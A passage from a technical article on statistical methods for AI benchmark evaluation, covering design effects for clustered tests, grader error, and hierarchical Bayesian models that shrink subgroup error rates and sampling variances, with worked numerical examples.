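This formula uses only the J cluster averages. With 8 templates, the variance estimate has about 7 degrees of freedom however many runs each template gets, while 40 independent results would give 39. By the normal approximation, the estimate's relative standard deviation is 53% with 8 templates and 23% with 40 independent results. Both percentages are too low when failures are rare.

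A variance estimate of zero also becomes much more likely. If the templates' failure rates follow a beta distribution with mean 0.10 and ρ = 0.5, the chance of no failures in all 40 runs is 15%, compared with 1.5% for 40 independent tests at the same error rate.

Resampling does not solve the problem. A cluster bootstrap draws whole clusters at random, with replacement, and recalculates the score each time. On GSM-Symbolic, Qiu found that the bootstrap's 95% intervals covered the true score 93% of the time with 20 templates and 85% with 10. On SWE-bench Verified, coverage was 53% with 20 tasks from each of two repositories, and zero when all 40 tasks came from one repository, because every draw then returns the same cluster.

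*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a partial remedy for data with several texts per person, which is to add an artificial person before resampling. Some bootstrap samples then include that person, which should keep the interval from collapsing when nobody in the original sample shows an error. However, the artificial person's data also affect the interval's width.

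### Graders, severity scores and sampling weights

Grader mistakes change both the observed error rate and its variance. Suppose an automatic grader catches 80% of true failures and wrongly fails 5% of good answers. At a true error rate of 0.10, the observed rate is 0.80 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.125. To recover the true rate, the evaluator subtracts 0.05 and divides by 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75. After this correction, the variance per result is 0.125 × 0.875/0.75² = 0.194, compared with 0.09 for a perfect grader, so 100 answers graded this way give about the same precision as 46 graded perfectly.

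If the evaluator knows the grader's error rates, the variance still follows from θ_i and needs no separate prior. In practice the evaluator has to estimate those error rates too, and a mistake in them shifts every subgroup's estimate in the same direction, which shrinkage cannot correct. If the grader is worse on some task types than others, part of that difference in grading will appear in the results as a difference between true rates. The AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* describes a framework for assessing automatic graders while answering the evaluation's main question. Prediction-powered estimates, which combine a few human grades with many automatic ones, also have a variance that the binomial formula does not give.

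Unlike the mean of pass/fail results, the mean of severity scores does not determine their variance. On a scale from 0 to 10, a mean of 2 can come from answers that all score 2, with a variance of zero, or from one answer in five scoring 10 and the rest scoring 0, with a variance of 16. For these scores, s_i² therefore gives the joint normal model information that y_i does not.

Software for AI evaluation increasingly treats these kinds of data separately. Pilditch's tool uses an ordered logistic model for rubric scores and a third model for continuous scores. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) introduces a package that handles pass/fail, continuous and rubric scores, and reports no statistics for fewer than 15 results. That cutoff is sensible for a score estimated on its own, but a benchmark with ten tests per subgroup would get no subgroup estimates, even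 though shrinkage is meant for subgroups that small.

Sampling weights matter when the mix of tests differs from the mix of requests in use. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues weight task types by an operational profile, the expected distribution of user requests. An evaluator can do the same within a subgroup. If the weights are unrelated to whether the model fails, the design effect is approximately n_i Σw²/(Σw)², where n_i is the number of tests in the subgroup and w is the weight of each test. For 40 tests, 10 of them with triple weight, the design effect is 40 × 120/60² = 1.33, and the effective sample size is 30. The evaluator can calculate this factor exactly from the weights. If the model fails more often on the heavily weighted requests, the approximation no longer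 holds, and the evaluator has to estimate the variance from the weighted results.

### Why to shrink the design effect

For clustered pass/fail results, the evaluator has a noisy variance estimate for each subgroup and wants to steady it with the others. The obvious target is the raw variance σ_i². But it is a product,

σ_i² = D_i × θ_i(1 − θ_i)/n_i,

where D_i is the design effect. The evaluator knows n_i, and the model for the means already estimates θ_i. Only D_i is new. The argument for shrinking D_i instead of σ_i² follows from this product and does not come from a published comparison of the two.

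Suppose two subgroups have true error rates of 0.02 and 0.20, and each has 8 templates, 5 runs per template and a design effect of 3. Their sampling variances are 0.0015 and 0.012, which differ by a factor of eight. A prior for σ_i² has to be wide enough to allow for such differences, so it shrinks each noisy estimate less. A prior for D_i can be much narrower, because the design effect is the same in both subgroups.

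Dividing by the binomial variance also removes noise that the rate and the variance share. With one run per prompt, the usual variance estimate is s_i² = y_i(1 − y_i)/(n_i − 1), which is as unreliable as the error rate itself. Dividing it by the binomial variance, y_i(1 − y_i)/n_i, gives the estimated design effect. This equals n_i/(n_i − 1) in every subgroup with at least one pass and one failure, so it has no sampling noise there. Shrinking the design effect therefore gives the binomial variance when the tests are independent, while shrinking the raw variance produces the distorted weights for B and C described earlier.

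With real clusters, a single subgroup's design effect is still a poor estimate. In the design with 8 templates, suppose all the failures fall in one template. One failure gives an estimated design effect of 1.03, and five failures give 5.7. With no failures the ratio is zero divided by zero. The evaluator should therefore pool the subgroups heavily, and do so by adding before dividing:

R = Σ s_i² / Σ [y_i(1 − y_i)/n_i].

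A subgroup without failures adds zero to both sums, so it causes no difficulty. R is slightly too high because y_i(1 − y_i) is on average a little below θ_i(1 − θ_i). If all subgroups have the same number of results n and the same design, R/(1 + R/n) corrects this. Pooling fifty subgroups with 7 degrees of freedom each gives 350 in total, which reduces the relative standard deviation from 53% to about 8% by the normal approximation. When k differs between subgroups, the evaluator should pool ρ and calculate each design effect as 1 + (k − 1)ρ.

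We can then account approximately for the pooled design effect in the beta-binomial model by dividing both the failures and the runs by it. A subgroup with no failures in 40 runs counts as having none in 13.3. With the Beta(3.5, 31.5) prior, its estimated error rate is 3.5/48.3 = 0.072, instead of the 0.047 that 40 independent passes would give. With 8 failures in 40 runs, the estimate is 0.128 instead of 0.153. A model with a separate failure probability for each template would avoid the approximation but take longer to compute.

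Qiu's results support borrowing ρ from other data, though they are for whole benchmark scores, not subgroups. Qiu estimated ρ on 15 of the original GSM-Symbolic questions and widened the usual intervals for the other 85 by the square root of the design effect. Coverage rose to between 93% and 98% on the clustered designs, including those where the cluster bootstrap's coverage was too low. On SWE-bench Verified, estimating ρ from ten earlier systems gave 94% to 95% coverage for the rest, and using only three worked nearly as well. The method failed when the measure was whether at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, with coverage as low as 76%.

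Estimates of ρ should be pooled only across clusters of the same kind, so a ρ of 0.74 for templates should not be averaged with one of 0.03 for repositories. The evaluator also has to calculate ρ within subgroups. Qiu shows why with MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems with no known templates. Treating its 35 combinations of subject and difficulty as clusters gave a ρ of 0.40, but the problem disappeared once every sample had the same mix of subjects and difficulties. In a subgroup analysis, a ρ calculated across the whole benchmark would similarly include differences between subgroups, which τ² already measures.

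The true design effects may also differ between subgroups, for example if one task type has near-identical prompts and another has varied ones. Full pooling would then make some intervals too narrow. With enough clusters per subgroup, the evaluator can give the ρ values a prior distribution and shrink them only partway toward a common value.

### Hierarchical models in AI evaluation

Researchers have begun to fit binomial hierarchical models to AI evaluations. In the GAIA study, Luettgau and colleagues used data from 11,650 attempts to compare a binomial model with a beta-binomial one, which adds extra variation to each combination of AI model, task and reasoning effort. Both used logistic regression for the average success rate, with effects for the AI model, the task and the amount of reasoning. The beta-binomial model fitted clearly better by a standard measure of predictive accuracy.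 It uses a single parameter φ to describe the extra variation across the whole dataset, so it completely pools the correlation, ρ = 1/(φ + 1).

The same study shows that shrinkage changes estimates little when samples are large. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The hierarchical estimates, 0.47 and 0.84, were close to the raw averages. Neither analysis can show whether the hierarchical estimates were nearer the truth, because nobody knew the true rates.

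Clusters of related results can also span several subgroups. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports an experiment in which novices attempted five laboratory tasks, either with a language model or with the internet alone. Each participant's results on different tasks are related, because skilled people tend to do better on all of them. Cross-validation of models with and without shrinkage across tasks favoured one that had both shrinkage and a separate skill level for each participant. Similarly, when one scenario or code repository supplies tests to several subgroups in an AI evaluation, the errors of the subgroup estimates are correlated.

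Simulations can check coverage because the true rate is known. Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 small evaluations with 3 to 100 questions each. With 100 independent questions, the usual 95% interval covered the true rate 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse with fewer questions. Wilson intervals, a standard correction for proportions, and simple Bayesian intervals both had close to the right coverage. When the questions came in clusters, only a Bayesian model of the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size.

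Part of that success comes from how the simulations were designed. Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from the same prior distribution that the Bayesian intervals used, and a Bayesian interval automatically has the right coverage when averaged over its own prior. They repeated the simulations with other distributions of true rates and found that Bayesian coverage was generally no worse than that of the usual intervals. This weaker result is the relevant one for an evaluator who does not know the right prior. The simulations also concern one overall rate, not many subgroup rates.

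*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends resampling at every level, starting with an agent's scenarios, then the configurations within them, then the individual runs. It warns that resampling only the runs greatly understates the uncertainty. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared a cluster bootstrap with hierarchical Bayesian models. On an agentic benchmark, the Bayesian estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. This stability is useful when tests are expensive, though a strong prior can also stabilize an estimate around the wrong value.

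These methods need labels for which prompts belong together. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) infer the clusters from the similarity of the prompts' text. They tested two language models on four sets of adversarial prompts, with 25 runs per prompt. Counting every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. Their clustered model reduced the mean absolute error of predictions for unseen prompts by 4% to 73%.

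The researchers split each known cluster between training and test data, so those predictions were for new prompts from clusters already in the training data. The reported clustered intervals also describe only the average success rate over the benchmark's own clusters, leaving out the uncertainty about which clusters a new benchmark would contain. This is why, for one model and one attack, the clustered interval (0.24 to 0.28) was narrower than the ordinary one (0.22 to 0.40), even though dependence between prompts should make an interval wider. An evaluator who used the clustered interval to calculate σ_i² would give the subgroup's own results too much weight.

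The link between rate and variance also affects when to stop testing. Pilditch's tool ends an evaluation once the interval for the score is narrow enough. In nine trials with about 200 items and ten runs each, it would have saved between 57% and 97% of the runs, with an average change in the score of 0.006. Intervals narrow fastest when the score is near 0% or 100%, so the rule could stop testing before a rare event has appeared. The tool therefore treats the interval as five times wider when the measured score is below 1%. It makes no such adjustment near 100%, so an evaluator looking for rare failures should score failures, not passes, as 1.

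## Fitting means and sampling variances together

For graded scores, the joint model shrinks noisy variance estimates in the same way that the Fay–Herriot model shrinks noisy error rates. It gives the sampling variances a common prior distribution, which pulls each variance estimate towards values typical of the other subgroups. Because the model estimates the means and variances together, the interval for each error rate also reflects uncertainty about its sampling variance.

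### The four lines of the model

The joint model adds two lines to the Fay–Herriot model:

y_i | θ_i, σ_i² ∼ N(θ_i, σ_i²)

θ_i ∼ N(x_i′β, τ²)

(n_i − 1)s_i²/σ_i² | σ_i² ∼ χ² with n_i − 1 degrees of freedom

σ_i² ∼ inverse-gamma(a, b_iγ)

The first two lines are the same as before, except that σ_i² is now unknown. The third line describes how the variance estimate s_i² varies around the true variance σ_i². If the results in a subgroup are independent and normal with equal variance, the third line is exact and s_i² is independent of the error in y_i. Neither is true when grades pile up at zero.

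The fourth line is the prior for the variances. A quantity has an inverse-gamma distribution if its reciprocal has a gamma distribution. Its density is proportional to (σ_i²)^(−a−1) exp(−b_iγ/σ_i²), which has a long right tail, and its mean is b_iγ/(a − 1) when a is above 1. The shape a controls how closely the variances cluster, and γ is a scale that all subgroups share. The constant b_i adjusts for sample size. (This a and b_i have nothing to do with the parameters of the beta prior for pass/fail results.)

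The fourth line also assumes that a subgroup's variance is unrelated to its error rate. This assumption cannot hold for independent pass/fail tests, and it is only roughly true for grades on a bounded scale, where grades that average close to zero can't vary much.

### How far a variance moves

Suppose for a moment that θ_i is known. Three parts of the model then involve σ_i²:

- from y_i: (σ_i²)^(−1/2) exp[−(y_i − θ_i)²/(2σ_i²)]
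- from s_i²: (σ_i²)^(−(n_i−1)/2) exp[−(n_i − 1)s_i²/(2σ_i²)]
- from the prior: (σ_i²)^(−a−1) exp[−b_iγ/σ_i²]

Their product is another inverse-gamma density, with shape n_i/2 + a and scale ½[(y_i − θ_i)² + (n_i − 1)s_i²] + b_iγ. Dividing the scale by the shape minus one gives the conditional mean of σ_i²:

[(y_i − θ_i)² + (n_i − 1)s_i² + 2b_iγ] / (n_i + 2a − 2).

To see the shrinkage, let v_i = [(y_i − θ_i)² + (n_i − 1)s_i²]/n_i. This is the natural estimate of σ_i² when θ_i is known. It combines the n_i − 1 degrees of freedom in s_i² with one more from the distance between y_i and θ_i. The conditional mean is then

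[n_i/(n_i + 2a − 2)] × v_i + [(2a − 2)/(n_i + 2a − 2)] × (prior mean).

The prior therefore has the same weight as 2a − 2 extra results. Sugasawa, Tamae and Kubokawa (2015), in *Bayesian Estimators for Small Area Models Shrinking Both Means and Variances*, suggest a = 2 and b_i = 1/n_i as defaults. The variance of an average is proportional to 1/n_i, so its prior mean should be too. The shape a should not grow with n_i, because a large subgroup's variance estimate should depend mostly on its own data. With these defaults, the weight on the subgroup's own data is n_i/(n_i + 2).

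This shrinkage is mild. The weight is 0.60 with three results, 0.80 with eight and 0.98 with a hundred. With eight results, the standard deviation of s_i² is 53% of the true variance, and the formula's factor of 7/10 only reduces it to 37%.

The default shape, a = 2, shrinks the variances only mildly because an inverse-gamma distribution with that shape has infinite variance, so the prior allows for subgroups with very different sampling variances. If the sampling variances differed by only about 30% (one standard deviation) after adjusting for sample size, the matching shape would be about 13. The prior would then count as much as 24 results, and a subgroup with eight results should get a weight of only 0.25 on its own variance.

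### Eight graded answers

Suppose an evaluator grades each answer from 0 (no fault) to 1 (complete failure) and uses the average grade as the error rate. One subgroup has eight answers with an average grade of 0.36 and an estimated sampling variance s_i² of 0.002, so its individual grades have a standard deviation of 0.13. A typical subgroup of this size has a sampling variance of 0.010, so the standard deviation of its grades is more than twice as large. The regression value is 0.20 and τ² is 0.0025.

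Take 0.26 as a provisional value for θ_i, so that y_i − θ_i = 0.10. Then

v_i = (0.10² + 7 × 0.002)/8 = 0.003,

and the conditional mean of the sampling variance is 0.8 × 0.003 + 0.2 × 0.010 = 0.0044. This is more than twice the plug-in value. The weight on the direct estimate falls from 0.0025/0.0045 = 0.56 to 0.0025/0.0069 = 0.36. With the new weight, the estimate is 0.36 × 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.20 = 0.26, which agrees with the provisional value.

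A full analysis averages over plausible values of θ_i and σ_i² instead of using a single value of each. With β and τ² held fixed, numerical integration gives an average weight of 0.39 and an estimate of 0.262, compared with 0.289 from the plug-in method. The standard error rises from 0.033 to 0.042. The results differ because the plug-in method treats the low noise suggested by eight unusually consistent grades as certain, while the full analysis allows for the possibility that the grades agreed by chance.

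The prior also helps when all eight grades are identical, which makes s_i² zero. Plugging in that zero would put a weight of 1 on the direct estimate. The term 2b_iγ keeps the conditional mean of σ_i² at or above 0.002, so the corresponding weight is at most 0.56.

### When the average itself is surprising

The distance between y_i and θ_i contributes to v_i, so an average far from the regression line raises the estimated variance. Maiti and colleagues point out that y_i and s_i² are independent if σ_i² is a fixed number, but both carry information about σ_i² once it has a prior. They contrast their model with an earlier method for gene-expression data, which shrinks each variance using s_i² alone and then plugs in the shrunken value.

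The effect is strongest in small subgroups, because the squared distance accounts for one of the n_i degrees of freedom in v_i. The next table shows the same calculation for other averages, with s_i² still 0.002.

| Direct estimate | Average sampling variance | Average weight | Joint estimate | Plug-in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.0035 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.36 | 0.0045 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
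| 0.50 | 0.0086 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| 0.80 | 0.034 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.53 |

The joint estimate rises at first and then falls as the observed average increases. A subgroup whose eight answers average 0.80 gets a lower estimate than one whose answers average 0.50. The normal prior on true rates makes a rate 12 standard deviations from the line practically impossible. The inverse-gamma prior on sampling variances has a long tail, so a huge variance is only unlikely. The model therefore attributes nearly all of the gap between the observed average and the line to noise. In the last row, the implied variance of a single grade is 0.27, which exceeds the maximum of 0.25 for grades between 0 and 1.

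This behaviour is useful if the extreme average is an accident, such as a batch of misgraded answers, but dangerous if the subgroup really is that bad, which is what a safety evaluator most needs to know. Eight grades that all lie near 0.80 are strong evidence of a real problem, and no evaluator should accept an estimate of 0.25 just because the model assumes a normal prior. An average weight far below that of other subgroups of the same size is a sign of this behaviour, and the remedy is to test the subgroup again.

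### Three ways to set the variance prior

The main versions of the joint model share the first three lines and differ in the fourth. The earliest version, by You and Chapman of Statistics Canada, appeared in a conference paper and then in a journal article, *Small area estimation using area level models and estimated sampling variances* (2006). It gives each σ_i² its own inverse-gamma prior with very small constants for both shape and scale. A later paper by You recommended 0.0001 for each. Such a prior is almost flat on the logarithm of the variance and carries no information from other subgroups.

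The conditional mean of σ_i² is then close to n_iv_i/(n_i − 2) and is not pulled towards a prior mean. In the graded example it is 0.024/6 = 0.0040, which is close to the shrinking version's 0.0044 only by coincidence. If s_i² were 0.030, three times the typical value, the nearly flat prior would give 0.037 and the shrinking version 0.024. You and Chapman's version does allow for uncertainty in the variance, because it averages over many possible values instead of using a single estimate.

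It does not solve the problem of a subgroup with eight identical grades. With constants of 0.0001, the conditional mean of the variance is about 0.00003 when θ_i equals y_i, so the direct estimate gets a weight of 0.99 and is barely shrunk. Maiti and colleagues object more generally that the results could be sensitive to constants the user has to choose.

Their own version estimates the prior's shape and scale from the data, along with β and τ², so it applies empirical Bayes to the variances as well as the means. If the subgroups' variances are similar, the estimated shape is large and the variances shrink strongly. With a shape of 10, for example, the prior is worth 18 results. In the graded example, the conditional mean would then be 0.0078 and the weight on the direct estimate 0.24.

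The likelihood has no closed form, so Maiti and colleagues maximise it with the EM algorithm, which alternates between two steps until the parameters stop changing. The first step uses the current parameters to calculate, for each subgroup, the expected value of θ_i and of a few functions of it. The second step uses those expectations to update the parameters. It regresses the expected θ_i on the features to get β, sets τ² to the average expected squared distance of θ_i from the regression line, and solves two equations numerically for the shape and scale of the variance prior.

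Each expectation in the first step is an integral, which Maiti and colleagues approximate by a weighted sum over 20 points. Dass, Maiti and colleagues (2012), in *Confidence interval estimation of small area parameters shrinking both means and variances*, fit the same model with random draws instead. They draw a value of θ_i from its normal prior and keep it with a probability that falls as its distance from y_i grows.

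The prior's shape parameter is hard to estimate, and both Sugasawa and colleagues and Tamae and Kubokawa found its maximum likelihood estimate unstable in simulations. The posterior variance of θ_i also leaves out the error in the estimated prior parameters, so Maiti and colleagues derive a correction. Dass and colleagues choose intervals using a rule that penalizes length and rewards containing the true value. The best interval under this rule contains the values of θ_i whose posterior density exceeds a threshold.

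The data determine the scale γ well but the shape poorly, so Sugasawa and colleagues learn γ and fix the shape. They put a uniform prior on β, τ² and γ.

| Version | Shape of the variance prior | Scale of the variance prior | Weight on own variance, eight results |
|---|---|---|---|
| You and Chapman | Fixed near zero | Fixed near zero | No shrinkage |
| Maiti and colleagues | Estimated | Estimated | 8/(6 + 2a), so 0.31 if a = 10 |
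| Sugasawa and colleagues | Fixed at 2 | Learned | 0.80 |

The last two also differ in how their priors treat subgroup size. In its basic form, Maiti and colleagues' prior for the sampling variance is the same for every subgroup, whatever its size. A subgroup with 80 results should have about a tenth of the sampling variance of one with 8, but a common prior pulls the two variances towards the same value. Setting b_i = 1/n_i avoids this because the subgroups then share a prior for the variance of a single result. An evaluator whose subgroups differ widely in size should prefer that form or use sample size as a predictor of the variance.

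In *On improving the estimates of the sampling variances via Global-Local priors*, Watakajaturaphon and Fúquene-Patiño (2026) criticise the fixed shape because it makes the amount of shrinkage depend only on n_i, regardless of how well the prior mean fits. They replace the shape a with αω_i + 1, where α is common to all subgroups and ω_i is specific to subgroup i. The weight on the subgroup's own variance becomes n_i/(n_i + 2αω_i), which equals the default weight when αω_i = 1.

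The prior for ω_i has a sharp peak at the predicted variance and a heavy right tail, so most variances can shrink strongly while a few outliers stay unshrunk. This suits a benchmark in which one task type has much more variable grades than the rest. But a subgroup with eight results provides little evidence about its own ω_i, so the flexibility should matter most in subgroups of moderate size.

### The Gibbs sampler, step by step

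A Gibbs sampler explores a complicated distribution by drawing one unknown at a time, given the current values of all the others. Sugasawa and colleagues chose their priors so that every one of these draws comes from a standard distribution. The evaluator starts with rough values, such as the plug-in variances and an ordinary regression, and then repeats five steps:

1. For each subgroup, calculate the weight w_i from the current variances. Draw θ_i from a normal distribution with mean w_iy_i + (1 − w_i)x_i′β and variance w_iσ_i². This is the Fay–Herriot estimate with its usual error.
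2. For each subgroup, draw σ_i² from the inverse-gamma distribution with shape n_i/2 + a and scale ½[(y_i − θ_i)² + (n_i − 1)s_i²] + b_iγ.
3. Regress the current θ_i on the features by ordinary least squares. Draw β from a normal distribution centred on the fitted coefficients, with covariance matrix τ²(X′X)⁻¹, where the rows of X are the x_i′.
4. Draw τ² from an inverse-gamma distribution with shape m/2 − 1 and scale ½Σ(θ_i − x_i′β)², where m is the number of subgroups.
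5. Draw γ from a gamma distribution with shape ma + 1 and rate Σ b_i/σ_i².

The last step pools information about the variances across subgroups. With the default constants, the mean of γ is (2m + 1)/Σ[1/(n_iσ_i²)], or about twice the harmonic mean of the single-result variances. With 50 subgroups, the relative standard deviation of γ is about 10%, given the current variances. A harmonic mean depends heavily on the smallest values, so a few subgroups with very small variances can lower γ for all the others.

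The evaluator discards the early draws because they reflect the starting values. Sugasawa and colleagues dropped 1,000 rounds and kept 5,000 in simulations, and dropped 5,000 and kept 95,000 in data analyses. You and Chapman ran five separate chains of 5,000 draws each, after discarding the first 1,000. Separate chains are a useful precaution because the sampler can move slowly when τ² is close to zero. The θ_i then lie near the regression line, so the next draw of τ² is small again.

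The estimate is the average of the retained draws of θ_i, and their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles give a 95% interval. A less noisy calculation, used by You and Chapman, averages each round's formula for the mean, w_iy_i + (1 − w_i)x_i′β, instead of the draws. The posterior variance is then the average of w_iσ_i² plus the variance of that mean across rounds. The plug-in method includes only the first term, calculated from one assumed variance. In the graded example, the two terms are 0.0015 and 0.0003.

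Uniform priors over an unlimited range are not probability distributions, so the evaluator has to know that the posterior is one. Otherwise a sampler can produce plausible numbers from a distribution that does not exist. Sugasawa and colleagues prove that the posterior is proper if

- m > p + 2, where p is the number of regression coefficients,
- every subgroup has more than one result, and
- no feature is a linear combination of the others.

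If m is also greater than p + 6, β, τ² and γ have finite posterior variances. The limits on m arise because the posterior density of τ² falls off like (τ²)^(−(m−p)/2) when τ² is large. With too few subgroups, this tail is too heavy for the area under the density, or the variance, to be finite.

A model with only a common mean thus needs at least four subgroups, and at least eight for finite variances. Most benchmarks have more than enough, but small surveys may not. Sugasawa and colleagues fitted a model with three regression coefficients to corn data from eight Iowa counties, which is enough counties to meet the first requirement but not the second. They report estimates of τ² of 0.28 and 0.37 for two forms of the model, with posterior standard deviations of 1.25 and 7.21. Those standard deviations mean little, because the true posterior variance of τ² is infinite. The county estimates do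 not have this problem.

### Features that predict the variance

Known features can improve the prior for the variances just as they improve the regression for the means. For example, the evaluator might expect grades to vary more on open-ended tasks than on short factual ones, or know how much an earlier model's grades varied on each task type. The predicted error rate can also be used as a feature, since grades near either end of a scale have less room to vary. Including it partly corrects for the assumption that variances and error rates are unrelated.

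Sugasawa and colleagues multiply the scale of the prior by exp(z_i′η), where z_i holds the features and η their coefficients. The features must not include a constant, because γ and the constant term could not be estimated separately. Doubling γ and subtracting log 2 from the constant term would leave the model unchanged.

η does not have a standard distribution, so the evaluator draws it with a Metropolis–Hastings step. The evaluator proposes a new η close to the current one and accepts it if it has a higher density. Otherwise, the evaluator accepts it with probability equal to the ratio of the new density to the old. Sugasawa and colleagues fixed the typical step size in advance. Watakajaturaphon and Fúquene-Patiño had convergence problems with that scheme and recommend adjusting the covariance of the proposals.

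Here, the proof that the posterior is proper also requires the sums Σaz_i and Σn_iz_i to have the same sign for each feature, which is certain if the feature is always positive. Analysts routinely centre features so that they average zero, which makes the first sum zero, so the proof no longer applies. The posterior may well still be proper, but an evaluator can avoid the question by using a positive feature, such as answer length.

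You's later model puts a normal distribution on the logarithm of the variance. *Self-Tuned Rejection Sampling within Gibbs and a Case Study* (2025) writes the fourth line as

log σ_i² ∼ N(z_i′η, δ²),

where δ² is the variance of the log variances around their regression line. This form allows a constant among the features, usually with the logarithm of n_i beside it. It also lets the data determine δ², and with it the strength of the shrinkage. The price is that σ_i² no longer has a standard conditional distribution, so each draw takes more work. As *Conjugate Modeling Approaches for Small Area Estimation with Heteroscedastic Structure* (2022) notes, most proposals for modelling the variances have this drawback and cannot use a plain Gibbs sampler.

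### How many degrees of freedom

The third line of the model sets how much weight s_i² gets in the sampler. If the true number of degrees of freedom, d_i, is smaller than n_i − 1, then d_i replaces n_i − 1 in the sampler, and d_i + 1 replaces n_i in the shape parameter of the inverse-gamma distribution.

Skewed grades can reduce it sharply. Maiti and colleagues refer to a method by Wang and Fuller that uses the fourth moment of the sampling errors. The idea is to choose the chi-squared distribution whose relative variance, 2/d_i, matches that of s_i². For independent results this gives

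d_i = 2n_i / [κ − (n_i − 3)/(n_i − 1)],

where κ is the average fourth power of a result's deviation from its mean, divided by the squared variance. For normal results κ is 3 and the formula returns n_i − 1. For exponential scores κ is 9, and eight results provide only 1.9 degrees of freedom instead of 7.

In the graded example, using 2 degrees of freedom would raise the conditional mean of the variance from 0.0044 to 0.0068 and reduce the weight on the direct estimate from 0.36 to 0.27. Eight grades are far too few to estimate κ, so the evaluator should divide each deviation by its subgroup's standard deviation and pool the results across all subgroups. The chi-squared distribution is still only an approximation, and it does not account for the correlation between a skewed subgroup's average and its variance.

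Complex sampling designs also reduce the degrees of freedom. For county estimates from the American Community Survey, a large US household survey, Maiti and colleagues cite a recommendation to use 0.36√n_i degrees of freedom. A county with 100 responses would then have 3.6 rather than 99. For an AI benchmark built from templates, where the degrees of freedom depend on the number of templates, b_i should be one over that number.

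### A formula that avoids simulation

Tamae and Kubokawa derive an approximation that needs no sampler or numerical integration. Averaging over σ_i² leaves a likelihood for θ_i proportional to

[1 + (y_i − θ_i)²/C_i]^(−(n_i/2 + a)), with C_i = (n_i − 1)s_i² + 2b_iγ.

This is the bell shape of a Student t distribution, whose heavy tails produce the reversal in the table above. When (y_i − θ_i)² is small compared with C_i, log(1 + x) is close to x, and the likelihood is nearly normal with variance

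σ̂_i² = [(n_i − 1)s_i² + 2b_iγ] / (n_i + 2a).

The evaluator puts σ̂_i² into the usual formula for the weight. For the eight graded answers, σ̂_i² is 0.034/12 = 0.0028, so the weight is 0.47 and the estimate is 0.275. Tamae and Kubokawa prove that, with the same parameters, the formula never shrinks a mean more than the exact calculation does. In their simulations, the formula lost very little accuracy.

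The formula ignores how a surprising subgroup average affects the estimate of that subgroup's variance. A subgroup that averages 0.80 keeps the weight of 0.47 and gets an estimate of 0.48, where the exact calculation gave 0.25. This is a poor approximation, but an estimate that is too high is safer than one that is too low for an evaluator looking for weak subgroups.

Tamae and Kubokawa estimate the parameters by matching averages in the data to their expected values. They include a new equation for the shape of the variance prior, which avoids the unstable maximum likelihood estimate. To measure the remaining uncertainty, they simulate many datasets from the fitted model and re-estimate the parameters on each. They also adjust the subgroup estimates so that their weighted average equals the overall direct estimate. Without this adjustment, the weighted average of the shrunken error rates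 usually differs from the reported overall rate.

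## Other ways to steady the variances

Methods simpler than the joint model replace each noisy s_i² with a more stable value, then fit the ordinary Fay–Herriot model. More flexible methods relax the inverse-gamma prior, and some also drop the assumption that a subgroup's variance is unrelated to its error rate.

### A single pooled variance

The simplest method assumes that individual results vary equally in every subgroup. Since n_is_i² estimates the variance of a single result, the evaluator averages these figures, weighting each by its degrees of freedom:

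V = Σ (n_i − 1)n_is_i² / Σ (n_i − 1).

The sampling variance of subgroup i is then V/n_i. With forty subgroups of eight graded answers each, V has 280 degrees of freedom and a relative standard deviation of about 8%, compared with 53% for a variance estimated from one subgroup. The value 0.0875/n_i used earlier for subgroups A, B and C came from a pooled variance of this kind. SureMap, a method designed for AI evaluations, also uses a pooled variance.

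If the subgroups share a variance, the error in V hardly matters. *Group-Linear Empirical Bayes Estimates for a Heteroscedastic Normal Mean* (Weinstein, Ma and colleagues, 2015) proves that a version of the James–Stein estimator never has a larger total expected squared error than the direct estimates, as long as it does not shrink them too much. The result still holds for a pooled variance with k degrees of freedom if the evaluator divides the limit on shrinkage by 1 + 2/k. With 280 degrees of freedom, that lowers the limit by less than 1%.

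The assumption of equal variances matters more. Let c be the relative standard deviation of the true single-result variances across subgroups. With many subgroups of the same size, V/n_i has a smaller mean squared error than s_i² when

c² < 2/(n_i − 3).

If the true variances differ by 30%, pooling is better for up to 25 results per subgroup. With eight results per subgroup, pooling is better as long as the variances differ by less than 63%.

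This comparison is an average, and pooling can still fail badly for an unusual subgroup. Suppose V/n_i is 0.010 but one subgroup's true sampling variance is 0.040. With τ² = 0.0025, its direct estimate gets a weight of 0.20 instead of 0.06, and its 95% interval covers the true value 88% of the time. Pooling also makes no use of evidence that a subgroup is unusually consistent. For the eight graded answers that averaged 0.36, pooling estimates 0.23 and the joint model estimates 0.26.

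### A generalized variance function

A generalized variance function predicts each variance from known features. The usual form is a regression on the log scale:

log s_i² = η₀ + η₁ log n_i + error.

The evaluator exponentiates the fitted values and uses them as the sampling variances. For independent results with equal spread, η₁ should be −1, which makes the method nearly the same as pooling. The regression can also include the features suggested earlier for the joint model's variance prior.

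The logarithm of a noisy variance estimate is too low on average. For normal data, this makes the exponentiated fit about 14% too low with eight results per subgroup and 44% too low with three. Adding log(d_i/2) − ψ(d_i/2) to each log variance before the regression removes the bias, where d_i is the degrees of freedom and ψ is the digamma function. Subgroups with identical grades have a sample variance of zero, which has no logarithm, and leaving them out makes the fitted variances too high. Gamma regression on the s_i² themselves avoids both problems.

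The predicted error rate is often the most useful feature, but the evaluator should not use y_i for it. For pass/fail results, a function that includes log[y_i(1 − y_i)] can reproduce the plug-in variances, along with their errors. The regression value x_i′β is safer because it depends much less on the subgroup's own sampling error. With a regression value of 0.10, subgroups B and C both get a variance of 0.009, and their estimates are 0.143 and 0.078. These almost match the beta-binomial results, whereas the plug-in variances gave estimates of 0.121 and zero.

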